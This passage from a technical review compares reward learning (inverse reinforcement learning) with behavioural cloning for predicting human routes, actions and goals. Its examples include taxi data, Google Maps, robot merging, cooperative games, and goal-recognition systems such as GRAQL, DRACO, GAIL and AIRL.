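The learned costs were most useful early in the trip and did slightly worse than Predestination 60% of the way through. Both methods apply Bayes' rule with the same prior over destinations and assume that the driver is trying to reach a destination efficiently, but only the first learns its costs from data. The Markov model, the only direct model of actions in the table, performed much worse than both throughout.

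The errors for the learned costs also depend on how the observer turns a posterior over destinations into one location. The figures above use the average location, weighted by probability. Predicting the most probable destination instead gave an error of 11.18 km after 10% of the trip, which is larger than the Markov model's error.

### Neural networks on Shanghai's roads

Tables of counts are weak baselines by modern standards. A neural network can take a description of the destination as input and generalise from similar cases, so it doesn't need an earlier trip to the same place. Zhao and Liang (2022), in *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling*, compared a learned reward with cloning by neural networks. They used six days of GPS records from Shanghai taxis in an area with 712 road links, and kept 24,470 passenger trips of at least 15 links each. On shorter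 trips, about 80% of drivers took the shortest path, and the models hardly differed.

Their main method is adversarial IRL, which trains two networks against each other. A policy network generates trips, and a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the generated choices from real ones. If $D$ is the discriminator's estimated probability that a choice is real, the reward for that choice is

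$$R = \log D - \log(1 - D).$$

The policy network learns by reinforcement learning to earn more of this reward, so its trips become more like real ones. The discriminator then trains on the new trips, and the process repeats. The method gives the discriminator a particular form so that researchers can extract a reward function from it after training.

Zhao and Liang used the same type of policy network for cloning. Its inputs included the length of the shortest path from the current link to the destination and the number of turns on that path, so a junction near an unfamiliar destination gives the network similar inputs to a junction near a familiar one. They also tested generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a policy against a discriminator in the same way but doesn't recover a reward function.

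On ordinary held-out trips, adversarial IRL scored best on every measure. Cloning and GAIL came next, and all three beat the standard statistical models of route choice. One of those, the recursive logit, is very similar to maximum entropy IRL with a linear reward. A neural network trained by cloning therefore predicted routes better than a simple reward model, the reverse of the Pittsburgh result.

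Zhao and Liang then held out some destinations, so that no test trip ended at a destination used in training. With 100 or 1,000 training trips, cloning did much worse than the other models, including the simple ones. With 10,000 trips, it did about as well as adversarial IRL, which improved only slightly between 1,000 and 10,000 trips.

The authors attribute this to cloning treating each choice as an independent example, regardless of where it leads. Adversarial IRL generates complete trips during training, so the policy is penalised for a turn that looks plausible but leads away from the destination. GAIL also generates complete trips, and it came close to adversarial IRL on the ordinary test. Part of the advantage over cloning may therefore come from training on whole generated trips rather than from recovering a reward. The adversarial IRL model also predicts the next turn directly from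 its policy network, without planning, as the clone does.

Practice also takes time. With 1,000 trips, training took about 20 minutes for cloning and two and a half hours for adversarial IRL.

### Route prediction at the scale of the world

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, Abueg and colleagues, 2024) uses a far larger network than the Shanghai one, with 200 million states, each a road segment, and about 110 million training trips. IRL is difficult at this size because each update of the reward requires planning again. The researchers split the world into regions with separate reward models, compressed the road graph, and replaced part of the maximum entropy calculation with one that requires less computation. Their algorithm considers all paths for the first $H$ steps and assumes the single best path after that. With $H = 10$, it gave the most accurate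 routes in their tests and trained 70% faster than the full calculation. They suggest that people may plan in a similar way, carefully for the first steps and roughly after that.

A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the driver's entire route. These are the results for nine cities, where two-wheelers include mopeds and scooters:

| Road costs | Cars | Two-wheelers |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted travel time | 40.3% | 45.1% |
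| Travel time plus hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% | 44.8% |
| Learned, linear in the road's features | 45.5% | 49.4% |
| Learned, neural network | 46.3% | 50.0% |
| Learned, separate value for each road segment | 49.3% | 54.1% |
| Learned, network plus separate values | 50.3% | 55.6% |

Barnes and colleagues report that learned rewards raised accuracy for cars worldwide from 42.8% with hand-tuned penalties to 49.6%, a relative gain of 15.9%. The relative gain for two-wheelers was 24.1%. The choice of IRL algorithm mattered much less, since the best one improved on the next best by only 0.4% for cars.

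Learning a separate reward for each road segment improved accuracy more than replacing the linear reward with a neural network did. In Nottingham, for example, the map wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed. The model learned from the traffic to give that segment a high reward, but this doesn't help it predict routes elsewhere. Even general preferences vary by region. Rewards learned in Barcelona were 9.1% less accurate in Syracuse than rewards learned in Syracuse.

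Barnes and colleagues chose to learn rewards partly because rewards take less storage than policies. If $S$ is the number of states and $A$ the number of actions in each, a table of rewards has $S \times A$ entries. A table of policies for every destination has $S^2 \times A$, because the best turn depends on where the driver is going. A neural network can compress the policy table, but the system would still have to run the network at every step of every requested route. With rewards, the system can compute each road's reward once and then find routes with a fast shortest-path search.

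These are good reasons to use IRL in a navigation service, but the study doesn't compare it with a directly learned policy. Cloning had caught up with IRL in Shanghai by 10,000 trips, so it's unclear how accurate it would be with 110 million. The study's trips also came from people who had the app's navigation switched on, so their routes presumably reflect its suggestions as well as their own preferences.

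Both kinds of route-choice model have since become more flexible. Kim, Kang and Sohn (2026), in *A Decision-Focused Neural Optimization Framework for Personalized Route Reproduction from Vehicle Trajectories*, describe sequence models such as RoutesFormer, which predict routes more accurately by picking up patterns across longer stretches of a trip. Their own method still assigns costs to roads but doesn't treat the driver's choice as random. A neural network uses facts about the driver, the trip and the traffic to estimate how costly each road seems to that driver. The method then predicts the route with the lowest total cost.

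Such a model is hard to train because a small change in the costs usually leaves the lowest-cost route the same, so the error gives no direction for adjusting them. Kim and colleagues get an approximate direction by perturbing the costs and running the route search again. They also add a penalty that keeps the costs close to average travel times, because many sets of costs produce the same route. They report that the method reproduces observed routes better than baseline route-choice models. However, it returns a single route rather than a probability for each route, so an observer couldn't use its output directly in Bayes' rule to infer a destination.

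### Drivers who react to a robot

A merging robot car has to predict how another driver will respond to its own move, often from data that doesn't include that move. *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (Swamy, Schulz and colleagues, 2019) studied this case in simulation. The robot car drives in the middle of three lanes, with a human driver behind it and trucks blocking the middle and right lanes ahead. Its best plan is to move into the left lane in front of the human, who will slow down to make room.

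The reward-based model assumes that the driver maximises a weighted sum of features, such as progress and distance from other cars, and learns the weights by IRL. The alternative is a neural network that predicts the driver's actions directly from recent movements and the robot's plan. The researchers call it a black box because it assumes nothing about the driver's aims. Both models began with data from a human driving alone.

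When the models were trained only on the initial data, the robot using the reward-based model merged in front of the human, while the robot using the black-box model waited for the human to pass. The initial data included no other car for the human to react to, so the black-box model had learned that the robot's plan doesn't affect what the human does. The reward-based model could predict a reaction because its designers had included a feature for avoiding collisions.

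More data did not necessarily help the black-box model match the reward-based model. Recordings of a robot driving past at constant speed contained only mild human reactions. Letting the robot collect its own data didn't help either, because it never tried to merge, so the data had no examples of a human making room. The black-box model caught up only when the researchers supplied data from the best possible robot policy, and it needed about ten times as much data as the reward-based model.

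The simulated human in that experiment behaved exactly as the reward-based model assumed. Swamy and colleagues therefore changed the human in eight ways, including blind spots, planning only one step ahead, and speeding up to stay in front of the robot. The robot with the reward-based model still did better at first in every case, but the black-box model caught up in most cases with enough data.

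Swamy and colleagues measured the robot's reward, though, not the accuracy of its predictions. With the aggressive driver, the reward-based model wrongly predicted that the human would slow down, so the robot merged. This error happened to help because the robot planned only a few steps ahead, and with correct predictions it would have waited, which earned less over the whole drive. The researchers expect that black-box models would usually do better eventually, given enough data of the right kind. The study is better evidence about which data a direct model needs than about which model predicts real drivers better.

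### People playing cooperative games

Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, used recordings of real people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup. They predicted each action from all of that player's earlier actions. They used the game's own reward instead of learning one, so the study tests only the behaviour model.

The usual behaviour model is Boltzmann rationality, which maximum entropy IRL also uses. It makes the probability of a whole trajectory proportional to the exponential of its reward. Given the current state, the model ignores the person's earlier actions. If a commuter has taken the slower route A on four mornings, the model still predicts the better route B on the fifth morning with the same confidence as on the first. It treats each choice of A as an independent random error, although many people act out of habit.

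Laidlaw and Dragan apply the exponential to whole policies instead:

$$p(\pi) \propto \exp\{\beta J(\pi)\}.$$

Good policies are still more likely, but each person now has one policy and sticks to it, so early actions are evidence about later ones. Suppose the commuter has one of two habits, either taking A on nine mornings out of ten or taking B on nine out of ten. Because B is better, the A habit has a prior probability of 0.27 and the B habit 0.73. The predicted chance of A is 0.32 on the first morning. It rises to 0.72 after one morning on A and to 0.90 after four mornings on A.

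A real game has far too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan train a network, without human data, to produce a different policy for each random input, rewarding it for high returns and variety. They sample 50,000 policies, record a game played by each, and train a sequence model on these recordings alone to predict the next action.

Boltzmann rationality predicted the players' actions no better than random guessing in all three kitchen layouts. The policy distribution did nearly as well as behavioural cloning trained on other people's games in the same kitchens. The policy distribution adapted to each player within a game of about three minutes.

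These scores can mislead because most recorded actions were "stay", meaning the player did nothing. A model can score well by predicting "stay" most of the time, as a version that didn't use the reward did. Without those actions, that version predicted poorly and Boltzmann rationality looked better than before, though still worse than the other two. The policy distribution also picked the correct action slightly less often than cloning. Knowing the reward therefore helped, but only with a behaviour model that allowed for habits.

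Cloning won more clearly in a newer test. For *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) recorded five people building houses over 18 sessions in Minecraft, a game of placing and breaking blocks. The reward again came from the task, with a point for each correct block and a penalty for each wrong one. Two models learned to build from this reward by reinforcement learning, one using the PPO algorithm and the other using AlphaZero, which also searches ahead. The researchers compared these with cloning and with piKL, a hybrid that searches for high-reward actions but favours those that are likely under a cloned policy.

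| Model | Cross-entropy on human actions | House finished after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 99% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| Behavioural cloning | 1.89 | 41% |
| piKL | 1.98 | 75% |
| Human players | – | 80% |

Cross-entropy is the average negative log-probability a model assigns to the actions people took, so lower is better. If the scores use natural logarithms, cloning typically gave the actual action a probability of about 15%, and AlphaZero about 0.1%. The reward-based models built much faster than people and predicted that people would build at that speed too.

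Cloning predicted single actions best but fell well behind the human players when it built a house by itself, probably because of covariate shift. The hybrid was slightly worse at predicting the next action but stayed much closer to the human pace. It may therefore be the better choice for predicting what a person will have done ten minutes from now.

### Data, dynamics and new situations

In all of these studies, the reward-based models already had a road map, a model of the cars or a simulator of the game. An observer who doesn't know how actions change the world would have to learn that too, which would remove some of the advantage of learning a reward.

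| Test | Human data | Where the reward came from | What was new in the test | Which did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh taxis | Most of over 100,000 miles of driving | Learned from the drivers | Trips in the same city | Learned reward |
| Shanghai taxis | 100 to 10,000 trips | Learned from the drivers | Destinations | Learned reward up to 1,000 trips, about equal at 10,000 |
| Robot merging | None, the driver was simulated | Weights learned, features chosen by designers | The merge itself | Learned reward, judged by the robot's success |
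| Overcooked | Recorded games, used only for cloning | Given by the game | Games in the same kitchens | Cloning, with the policy distribution close behind |
| Minecraft | 18 sessions | Given by the task | Sessions by the same group | Cloning |

The source of the reward probably matters more than the amount of data, which does not explain the pattern by itself. Eighteen sessions were enough for cloning to predict better in Minecraft, but 1,000 trips were too few for new destinations in Shanghai. The taxi models learned from the drivers that people dislike left turns or avoid certain roads. The game rewards covered only the task, so they left out pauses, habits and the order in which someone likes to build. In Minecraft, piKL recovered most of what was missing by adding a policy cloned from the players.

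The game studies also tested people in much the same conditions as the training data, where cloning should do well. They did not test new conditions, such as a different kitchen layout. The merging and Shanghai experiments did change the situation, and cloning or its black-box equivalent did badly in them until it had enough data of the right kind.

Laidlaw and Dragan note that learning a reward with a very flexible model is equivalent to imitation and loses the benefit of needing little data. The separate values for road segments in Google Maps are a step in that direction. Predicting well on familiar roads is therefore not enough evidence that a reward will work under new conditions. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of travel research, treats a policy as sufficient for prediction, but would interpret a reward as a person's preferences only if it stays stable across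 specified settings.

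## Does training for goal prediction differ from training for path prediction?

In the Pittsburgh study, Ziebart and colleagues chose road costs that made the taxi drivers' whole routes likely, then used the same costs to guess where a driver was going. Gaurav and Ziebart (2019), in *Discriminatively Learning Inverse Optimal Control Models for Predicting Human Intentions*, point out that these are different tasks. Bayes' rule turns the true path probabilities into the true goal probabilities, but a fitted model only approximates the true ones, so the costs that describe routes best may not be best for telling destinations apart. Gaurav and Ziebart therefore fit the costs to the goals directly. In both of their tests, this predicted goals more accurately partway through a movement, but weaknesses in the tests make it hard to tell how large the gain is.

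### Two objectives for the same costs

Let the training data be trips $\tau_i$ with known goals $g_i$, and let $\theta$ be the cost weights, so that a path with feature counts $f$ costs $\theta \cdot f$. Path training maximises

$$\sum_i \log P_\theta(\tau_i \mid g_i).$$

Goal training cuts each trip short, keeps only the stretch from the start $A_i$ to some point $B_i$, and maximises

$$\sum_i \log P_\theta(g_i \mid A_i \to B_i).$$

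To find the gradient of the goal objective, take the logarithm of the earlier formula for the probability of an observed stretch:

$$\log P(A \to B \mid g) = -\theta \cdot f_{A \to B} + \log Z_{B \to g} - \log Z_{A \to g}.$$

The gradient of $\log Z_{A \to g}$ is minus the feature counts that the model expects on a trip from $A$ to $g$. Writing these expected counts as $\bar f_{A \to g}$ gives

$$\Delta_g = \nabla_\theta \log P(A \to B \mid g) = \bar f_{A \to g} - \big(f_{A \to B} + \bar f_{B \to g}\big).$$

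This is the model's initial expectation for the whole trip minus its expectation given the part observed so far. When $B$ is the goal, the trip is complete and $\Delta_g$ is the usual path gradient, with its sign reversed because $\theta$ measures costs instead of rewards.

By Bayes' rule, the log-probability of the true goal $g^*$ is

$$\log P(g^* \mid A \to B) = \log P(A \to B \mid g^*) + \log P(g^*) - \log \sum_g P(A \to B \mid g)\, P(g).$$

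The first term contributes $\Delta_{g^*}$, and the prior contributes nothing because it doesn't depend on $\theta$. Differentiating the logarithm of the sum gives each goal's $\Delta_g$ weighted by that goal's share of the sum, which is its posterior probability. The result is

$$\nabla_\theta \log P(g^* \mid A \to B) = \Delta_{g^*} - \sum_g P(g \mid A \to B)\, \Delta_g.$$

Goal training makes the observed part of a trip more likely under the true goal and less likely under other goals, especially those the model currently rates as probable. Once the model gives the true goal a probability of 1, the trip's gradient is zero and it no longer affects training.

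### What goal training ignores

If the features and weights are the same for all goals, the observed feature counts $f_{A \to B}$ cancel, just as the cost of the path already travelled cancels in the goal posterior. The update then depends only on how $\bar f_{A \to g} - \bar f_{B \to g}$, the change in expected feature counts for the rest of the trip, differs between goals, so a preference that affects trips to every goal equally has no effect on training.

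Suppose every trip begins in a town, where the driver chooses nine times between two streets that soon rejoin, one a kilometre longer than the other. The driver then reaches a fork where the left branch is a kilometre shorter to $X$ and the right branch is a kilometre shorter to $Y$. Drivers take the shorter street 60% of the time in town and the shorter branch 90% of the time at the fork. The model has a single weight, the penalty per kilometre.

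Path training fits the average of the ten choices, which is 63%. If half the trips go to each destination, the path-trained model gives $X$ a probability of 0.63 after a left turn, but the correct figure is 0.90. Goal training ignores the choices in town and learns a higher cost per kilometre, about 2.2 instead of 0.53, which gives the correct figure. If 70% of trips go to $X$, the path-trained model gives $Y$ a probability of 0.42 after a right turn and so predicts $X$, while the goal-trained model gives $Y$ the correct probability of 0.79. More data would not help the path-trained model, because one weight cannot describe both kinds of choice.

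However, the goal-trained model is worse at predicting actions. It predicts that drivers will take the shorter street in town 90% of the time, but they take it only 60% of the time. Gaurav and Ziebart tested only goal predictions, so their results don't show how much path accuracy their method loses. A robot that needs to predict both goals and paths could use separate models. For instance, *Joint Prediction of Human Motions and Actions in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) pairs a predictor of arm movements with a classifier that updates its estimate of the person's intention during each reach.

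Goal training also takes more computation, because it needs expected counts for every candidate goal, while path training needs them only for the goal that the driver reached. The designer therefore has to list the candidate goals in advance.

The best weights are also harder to find, because the goal objective contains $\log Z$ with both plus and minus signs and may have several peaks. With predictable roads, the path objective has no false peaks because $\log Z$ appears only with a minus sign. Gaurav and Ziebart therefore start from the path-trained weights, so the result should predict the training goals at least as well as path training does, though not necessarily goals in new data. In practice, starting from zero or random weights led to very similar solutions.

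### Costs for a moving hand

Gaurav and Ziebart tested their method on hand and arm movements, where the road-map calculation does not work because positions and speeds vary continuously. They used inverse linear-quadratic regulation, which Monfort, Liu and Ziebart (2015), in *Intent Prediction and Trajectory Forecasting via Predictive Inverse Linear-Quadratic Regulation*, had applied to the same kind of problem. The state $s_t$ lists the hand's position, velocity and acceleration in three dimensions, plus a constant, and the action $a_t$ is a velocity. The next state is a linear function of the current state and action plus random noise:

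$$s_{t+1} = A s_t + B a_t + \epsilon_t.$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are fixed matrices, not places on a map. The cost of each step is quadratic, as is a final penalty for ending far from the goal state $s_g$:

$$\text{cost}(s_t, a_t) = \begin{bmatrix} a_t \\ s_t \end{bmatrix}^{\!\top}\! M \begin{bmatrix} a_t \\ s_t \end{bmatrix}, \qquad \text{cost}(s_T) = (s_T - s_g)^\top M_f\, (s_T - s_g).$$

The matrices $M$ and $M_f$ contain the learned weights. The model uses the soft Bellman equations of maximum causal entropy IRL, but integrates over actions instead of summing. Because the motion is linear and the costs are quadratic, the integral has an exact solution. The value function stays quadratic at every step, and the policy is a normal distribution whose mean is a linear function of the state. The backward pass then takes one set of matrix updates per time step. Monfort and colleagues computed predictions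 for 63 test movements in about one second.

$M$ penalises only velocity and acceleration, and $M_f$ penalises only distance from the target, so that the costs carry over to targets in new places. The model also needs the movement's duration, which it estimates from the remaining distance to each target. Nearer targets get a higher prior probability.

### The two tests

The pointing data come from *Goal-Predictive Robotic Teleoperation from Noisy Sensors* (Schultz, Gaurav and colleagues, 2017). Eighteen people stood in front of a depth camera and moved their arms to make a robot's arm reach for one of five balls hanging on the same side of the robot as that arm. Each person made 60 reaches, 1,080 in total. The balls hung in different places from those used in training.

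The household data are from CAD-120, a set of 120 depth-camera videos of people doing things such as making cereal or taking medicine. Gaurav and Ziebart split these into shorter activities, such as reaching, pouring and drinking, and trained separate costs for each. They held out 10% of the data for testing. The table shows how often each model was correct:

| Share of movement seen | Pointing, path-trained | Pointing, goal-trained | Household, path-trained | Household, goal-trained |
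|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 28.6% | 28.6% | 80.9% | 81.8% |
| 40% | 28.6% | 35.7% | 82.5% | 86.4% |
| 60% | 64.3% | 92.8% | 84.1% | 90.1% |
| 80% | 100% | 100% | 90.4% | 100% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the pointing test, goal training made the most difference around the middle of the movement. Its log loss after about 50% of the reach matched that of path training after 70%. Near the end, guessing the nearest ball was also always right.

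The paths to different balls may be too similar at the start for any choice of costs to separate them. *Workspace Optimization Techniques to Improve Prediction of Human Motion During Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) tries to make goals easier to tell apart by rearranging the objects on a table. This made predictions significantly more accurate than in the baseline layouts.

The gain of 28.5 percentage points at 60% is probably based on very few reaches. Gaurav and Ziebart don't state the size of the test set, but nearly all the pointing accuracies are multiples of one fourteenth. The path-trained model's 64.3% is 9 out of 14, and the goal-trained model's 92.8% is 13 out of 14. This suggests that they tested only 14 of the 1,080 reaches, in which case the goal-trained model led by one reach at 40% and four at 60%. Even if the models differed only on those four reaches, two equally good models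 would produce such a one-sided result one time in eight.

The nearest-ball rule is the exception to the pattern, with a reported accuracy of 58.6% at 60% of the movement. This may be a misprint for 78.6%, or 11 out of 14. The recall in the same column is 39.3%, which is half of 78.6%, and recall is about half the accuracy in every other entry below 100%. If the correct figure is 78.6%, the nearest-ball rule did better than the path-trained model at that point.

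The recordings also depend partly on the models. In two thirds of the reaches, Schultz and colleagues used software that could steer the robot's arm towards the ball that a path-trained model considered most likely. This would make the movement more direct if the model guessed correctly, but pull the arm towards another ball if it didn't. It's unclear which model this would favour.

Gaurav and Ziebart also cite a logistic regression model trained directly to predict the goal from features such as the direction and speed of the movement. After 60 time steps, a little over half of an average reach, it scored 57.9%. If the test was comparable, a training objective that matches the task is not enough, and the model of how people move towards goals also matters.

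In the household comparison, the two models were probably tested on different test sets. The path-trained results are identical to those Monfort and colleagues published for their 63 test movements, so Gaurav and Ziebart appear to have copied them rather than run the model again. But the goal-trained model's scores of 81.8% and 86.4% don't match any number of correct answers out of 63. The activities may also have differed, since Monfort and colleagues merged each "moving" segment with the activity that followed it.

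Goal training may also have a drawback that accuracy doesn't show. At 60% of the movement, the goal-trained model had lower macro recall, 87.5% compared with 94.2%. Macro recall averages the accuracy for each activity, so rare activities count as much as common ones. If the test sets were similar, goal training improved predictions for common activities but worsened them for some rare ones.

Both household models also received the start and end times of each activity. Without these times, the accuracy of Monfort and colleagues' model at 60% fell from 84.1% to 76.1%.

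### When does it help to train on the goal?

Path training and goal training correspond to two general kinds of classifier in machine learning. A generative classifier, like path training, learns how likely each input is under each label and then applies Bayes' rule. A discriminative classifier, like goal training, learns the probability of each label given the input. *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (Ng and Jordan, 2001) compares the two by fitting the same family of models both ways. It shows that the discriminative version is at least as accurate with unlimited data, but that the generative version can approach its own best accuracy with far fewer examples. For the simple classifiers studied, with $n$ input features, the number of examples needed can grow only with $\log n$ for the generative version, compared with $n$ for the discriminative one.

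This casts doubt on Gaurav and Ziebart's suggestion that limited data explains the mismatch. If anything, scarce data should favour path training, which uses every step of a trip, while goal training mainly uses one label per trip. A more likely explanation is that the path model is wrong in some way, as in the example of the town and the fork. People's hands probably don't minimise a quadratic cost exactly. Varying the amount of training data would help to separate the two explanations, but neither experiment did this.

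Later results on text classification partly support Ng and Jordan. Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Generative or Discriminative?*, trained transformers, the type of neural network behind modern language models, on nine datasets. With 12 layers, the generative models did better with few examples, but their lead shrank as the data grew. With one layer, all the models performed close to random guessing when data was scarce, and only the discriminative one improved with more data.

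With plenty of data and 12 layers, the best model learned to predict both the label and hidden words in the text. Kasa and colleagues suggest that learning about the input helped the model generalise. Starting goal training from path-trained weights may have a similar benefit, since the model first learns how people move.

Path likelihood is still a standard objective for learning rewards, and Gammelli and colleagues teach it in their 2026 textbook. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) lists Bayesian inference over candidate goals as a key approach in human-robot collaboration.

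Some newer systems are trained end to end to predict goals and use no reward function when making predictions. In *Goal Recognition as a Deep Learning Task*, Chiari, Gerevini and colleagues (2022) trained a network to predict the facts that make up a goal, such as which block should be on top of which, after seeing 30% to 70% of the actions in a plan. It was faster and more accurate than a leading planning-based recogniser across six planning domains. But the training examples came from a planner, so the system still depended on a model of how agents reach goals. In *GRAML*, Shamir and Mirsky (2025) instead train a network to judge whether two partial trajectories lead to the same goal, so it can recognise a new goal from a single example.

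## Is a reward function needed to recognise a goal, or is an imitated policy enough?

An observer who has watched an agent pursue each of its possible goals can recognise the current goal from imitated policies, without a reward function. In simulations, imitated policies worked far better than policies trained on an assumed reward for recognising the goals of agents with fixed habits. A learned reward is most useful when the environment changes after training. But the experiments on this measured how well a simulated robot performed a task in new conditions, not how well an observer recognised its goal.

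*Online Dynamic Goal Recognition in Gym Environments* (Shamir, Elhadad and colleagues, 2025) defines a goal recognition problem as a triple $\langle T, G, O \rangle$. The domain theory $T$ describes the environment, $G$ is the set of candidate goals, and $O$ is the sequence of observations. The answer is the goal $g$ in $G$ that best explains $O$. Methods differ in what $T$ contains and in how they define the best explanation. Most assume that the agent is pursuing exactly one goal in $G$, so if its real goal is not in $G$, every possible answer is wrong.

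### Scoring goals with a planner

*Plan Recognition as Planning* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2009) uses a domain theory that lists the available actions with their costs and effects. A goal explains the observations if at least one lowest-cost plan for it contains the observed actions in the order they were observed. In the paper's example, an agent starts in room A and may be heading for room C, I or K. The observer sees it go from A to B and later from F to G. At least one shortest route to I and one to K include both moves, but no shortest route to C does, so the method rules out C.

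An agent that takes a single wasteful step can fail this test for every goal, including its own. A year later Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, therefore replaced the test with a probability. Let $c(g, O)$ be the cost of the cheapest plan for $g$ that contains the observed actions, and $c(g, \bar O)$ the cost of the cheapest plan that does not. Then

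$$\frac{P(O \mid g)}{P(\bar O \mid g)} = \exp\{-\beta\,[c(g, O) - c(g, \bar O)]\},$$

and Bayes' rule gives the goal posterior.

Suppose a walker's first step is east, each step costs 1 and $\beta$ is 1. Her shop is three blocks east and three north, her workplace is three east and three south, and her bank is three blocks due east. The shortest routes to the shop and the workplace take six steps whether or not she starts east, so for each of these goals the cost difference is zero and the first step has a probability of 0.5. The shortest route to the bank takes three steps if she starts east and five if she doesn't, which gives the step a probability of 0.88. With equal priors, the posterior is 0.47 for the bank and 0.27 for each of the others. The 2009 test would have kept all three goals without ranking them.

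The formula uses only the best plan that fits the observations and the best plan that doesn't, whereas maximum entropy IRL adds up all the paths. Ramírez and Geffner point out that if a goal has four equally good plans and only one fits the observations, this approximation gives the observations a probability of one half when it should be one quarter.

The method also has to solve two planning problems per goal after the observations arrive. In a test where an agent was spelling one of 20 possible words with blocks, an optimal planner took about 24 minutes per problem when given half of the actions. A fast planner that stops at the first plan it finds took 53 seconds, but the true word was among its top-ranked answers in only 54% of cases, compared with 100% for the optimal planner.

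### Replacing the planner with trained policies

*Goal Recognition as Reinforcement Learning* (Amado, Mirsky and Meneguzzi, 2022) introduces GRAQL, a system that does the slow computation in advance. GRAQL uses Q-learning, which builds a table of the expected return $Q(s,a)$ from each action in each state. It learns one table per candidate goal, with a reward of 100 for reaching that goal and 0 for any other step. To recognise a goal, GRAQL compares the observed actions with each table. One version adds up the actions' Q-values, and another turns the table into a policy and measures how far that policy is from one that always chooses the observed actions.

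Amado and colleagues tested GRAQL on block stacking, the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and a grid, with four candidate goals each. They report F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of a recogniser's answers that are right) and recall (the share of true goals it finds). With only 10% of the steps visible, the policy version scored 0.80 on block stacking and the 2010 planning method scored 0.39. The planning method usually included the true goal but often tied it with others. When they added wrong moves and showed half of the steps, the policy version scored 0.40 and the planning method scored 0.71. Adding up Q-values scored 0.90 in that test, so how a system compares actions with a policy can matter as much as how it learned the policy.

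Amado and colleagues call the rewards that lead an agent to choose one action over another "redundant" for goal recognition. They argue against an earlier system that learned the agent's rewards by IRL before recognising its goal. GRAQL does use a reward function, but its designers write it, and it rewards only reaching the goal. For the walk to the shop, with the paper's discount factor of 0.9, a fully learned table gives north and east a value of 59 each, and south and west 48 each. GRAQL makes each action's probability proportional to its value, so north and east get 0.28 each and south and west get 0.22 each. The table cannot include a preference for the park, and a step in the wrong direction is only slightly less likely than a step in the right one.

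A table also needs discrete states and actions, which a robot arm doesn't have. *Goal Recognition using Actor-Critic Optimization* (Nageris, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2025) introduces DRACO to remove this limit. DRACO trains a neural network policy for each goal, with a reward that increases as the agent gets closer to the goal. The policies don't need to be optimal, but each must resemble the agent's behaviour for its own goal more than its behaviour for any other. On a simulated robot arm, where GRAQL had to divide space into small cells, DRACO took about 14 minutes to train on average, while GRAQL took over 18 hours. DRACO also recognised goals at least as well, and usually better.

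DRACO measures the mismatch between an observed action and a policy with either a Wasserstein-based measure or a Z-score. The Wasserstein-based measure is the distance between the observed action and an action sampled from the policy. The Z-score is the number of standard deviations between the observed action and the policy's average action. Suppose the arm moves by 0.5. The policy for goal A predicts 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the policy for goal B predicts 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.4. The Z-scores are 2 for A and 1 for B, so B ranks as the better match even though the observed movement has nearly twice the probability density under A's policy. The Z-score favours policies with large standard deviations, which may be why Nageris and colleagues found it better than the Wasserstein measure only after long training, when the standard deviations had settled.

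Nageris and colleagues tested DRACO on an observed agent that was itself a reinforcement learning system, trained with a different algorithm from DRACO's. This checks that DRACO doesn't depend on one algorithm, but a person who goes out of her way to pass a park is a harder case. They suggest learning the policies by imitation as future work.

### Three ways to imitate the agent

The example of the walker and the park comes from a system called GRAIL. For each candidate goal $g$, Elhadad and colleagues collect demonstrations of the agent pursuing that goal and train a policy $\pi_g$ to imitate them, so the policy can learn the agent's habits. They compare three training methods. The simplest, behavioural cloning, needs only the recorded states and actions.

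Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) comes from Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*. They ask why a system that only has to imitate should learn a cost function at all, and support the question with a theorem about occupancy measures. The occupancy measure of a policy is the discounted number of times it visits each state and takes each action there:

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = \pi(a \mid s) \sum_t \gamma^t P(S_t = s \mid \pi).$$

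Ho and Ermon prove that if inverse reinforcement learning can choose any cost function, with no penalty for complexity, then reinforcement learning on that function gives a policy with exactly the demonstrator's occupancy measure. Each occupancy measure belongs to only one policy, so this process recovers the demonstrator's policy. A system can therefore try to learn that policy directly, without first learning a cost function.

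GAIL trains the policy against a discriminator, as in the Shanghai taxi study. The discriminator estimates the probability $D(s,a)$ that a choice came from the demonstrator, and the policy receives the reward $-\log(1 - D(s,a))$, which is higher for choices that look like the demonstrator's.

Suppose the walker goes north from home on 90% of her trips and the policy does so on 60%. If both leave home equally often, the best discriminator gives a move north a probability of $0.9/(0.9+0.6) = 0.6$ of coming from the walker, and a move east $0.1/(0.1+0.4) = 0.2$. The rewards are 0.92 for north and 0.22 for east, so the policy learns to go north more often. Once it also goes north 90% of the time, $D$ is one half for both actions and the rewards are equal. The discriminator then no longer shows which direction the walker prefers, which is why GAIL doesn't recover a reward function.

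In physics simulations, GAIL usually needed fewer demonstrations than cloning to perform well. On the hardest task, making a humanoid walk, GAIL matched the expert at every dataset size tested, while cloning never got above 60% of the expert's performance. Cloning did better on a reaching task. GAIL needed about as much practice in the simulator as it took to train the expert from the true reward, while cloning needed none.

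Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), from Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trains a policy against a discriminator in the same way, but builds the discriminator from a learned function $f$ and the current policy:

$$D(s,a) = \frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)} + \pi(a \mid s)}.$$

The policy receives the same reward as in the Shanghai study, $\log D - \log(1 - D)$, which here simplifies to $f(s,a) - \log \pi(a \mid s)$. This is the objective of maximum causal entropy IRL, with $f$ as the reward. Unlike GAIL's discriminator, $f$ still contains information about the agent after training.

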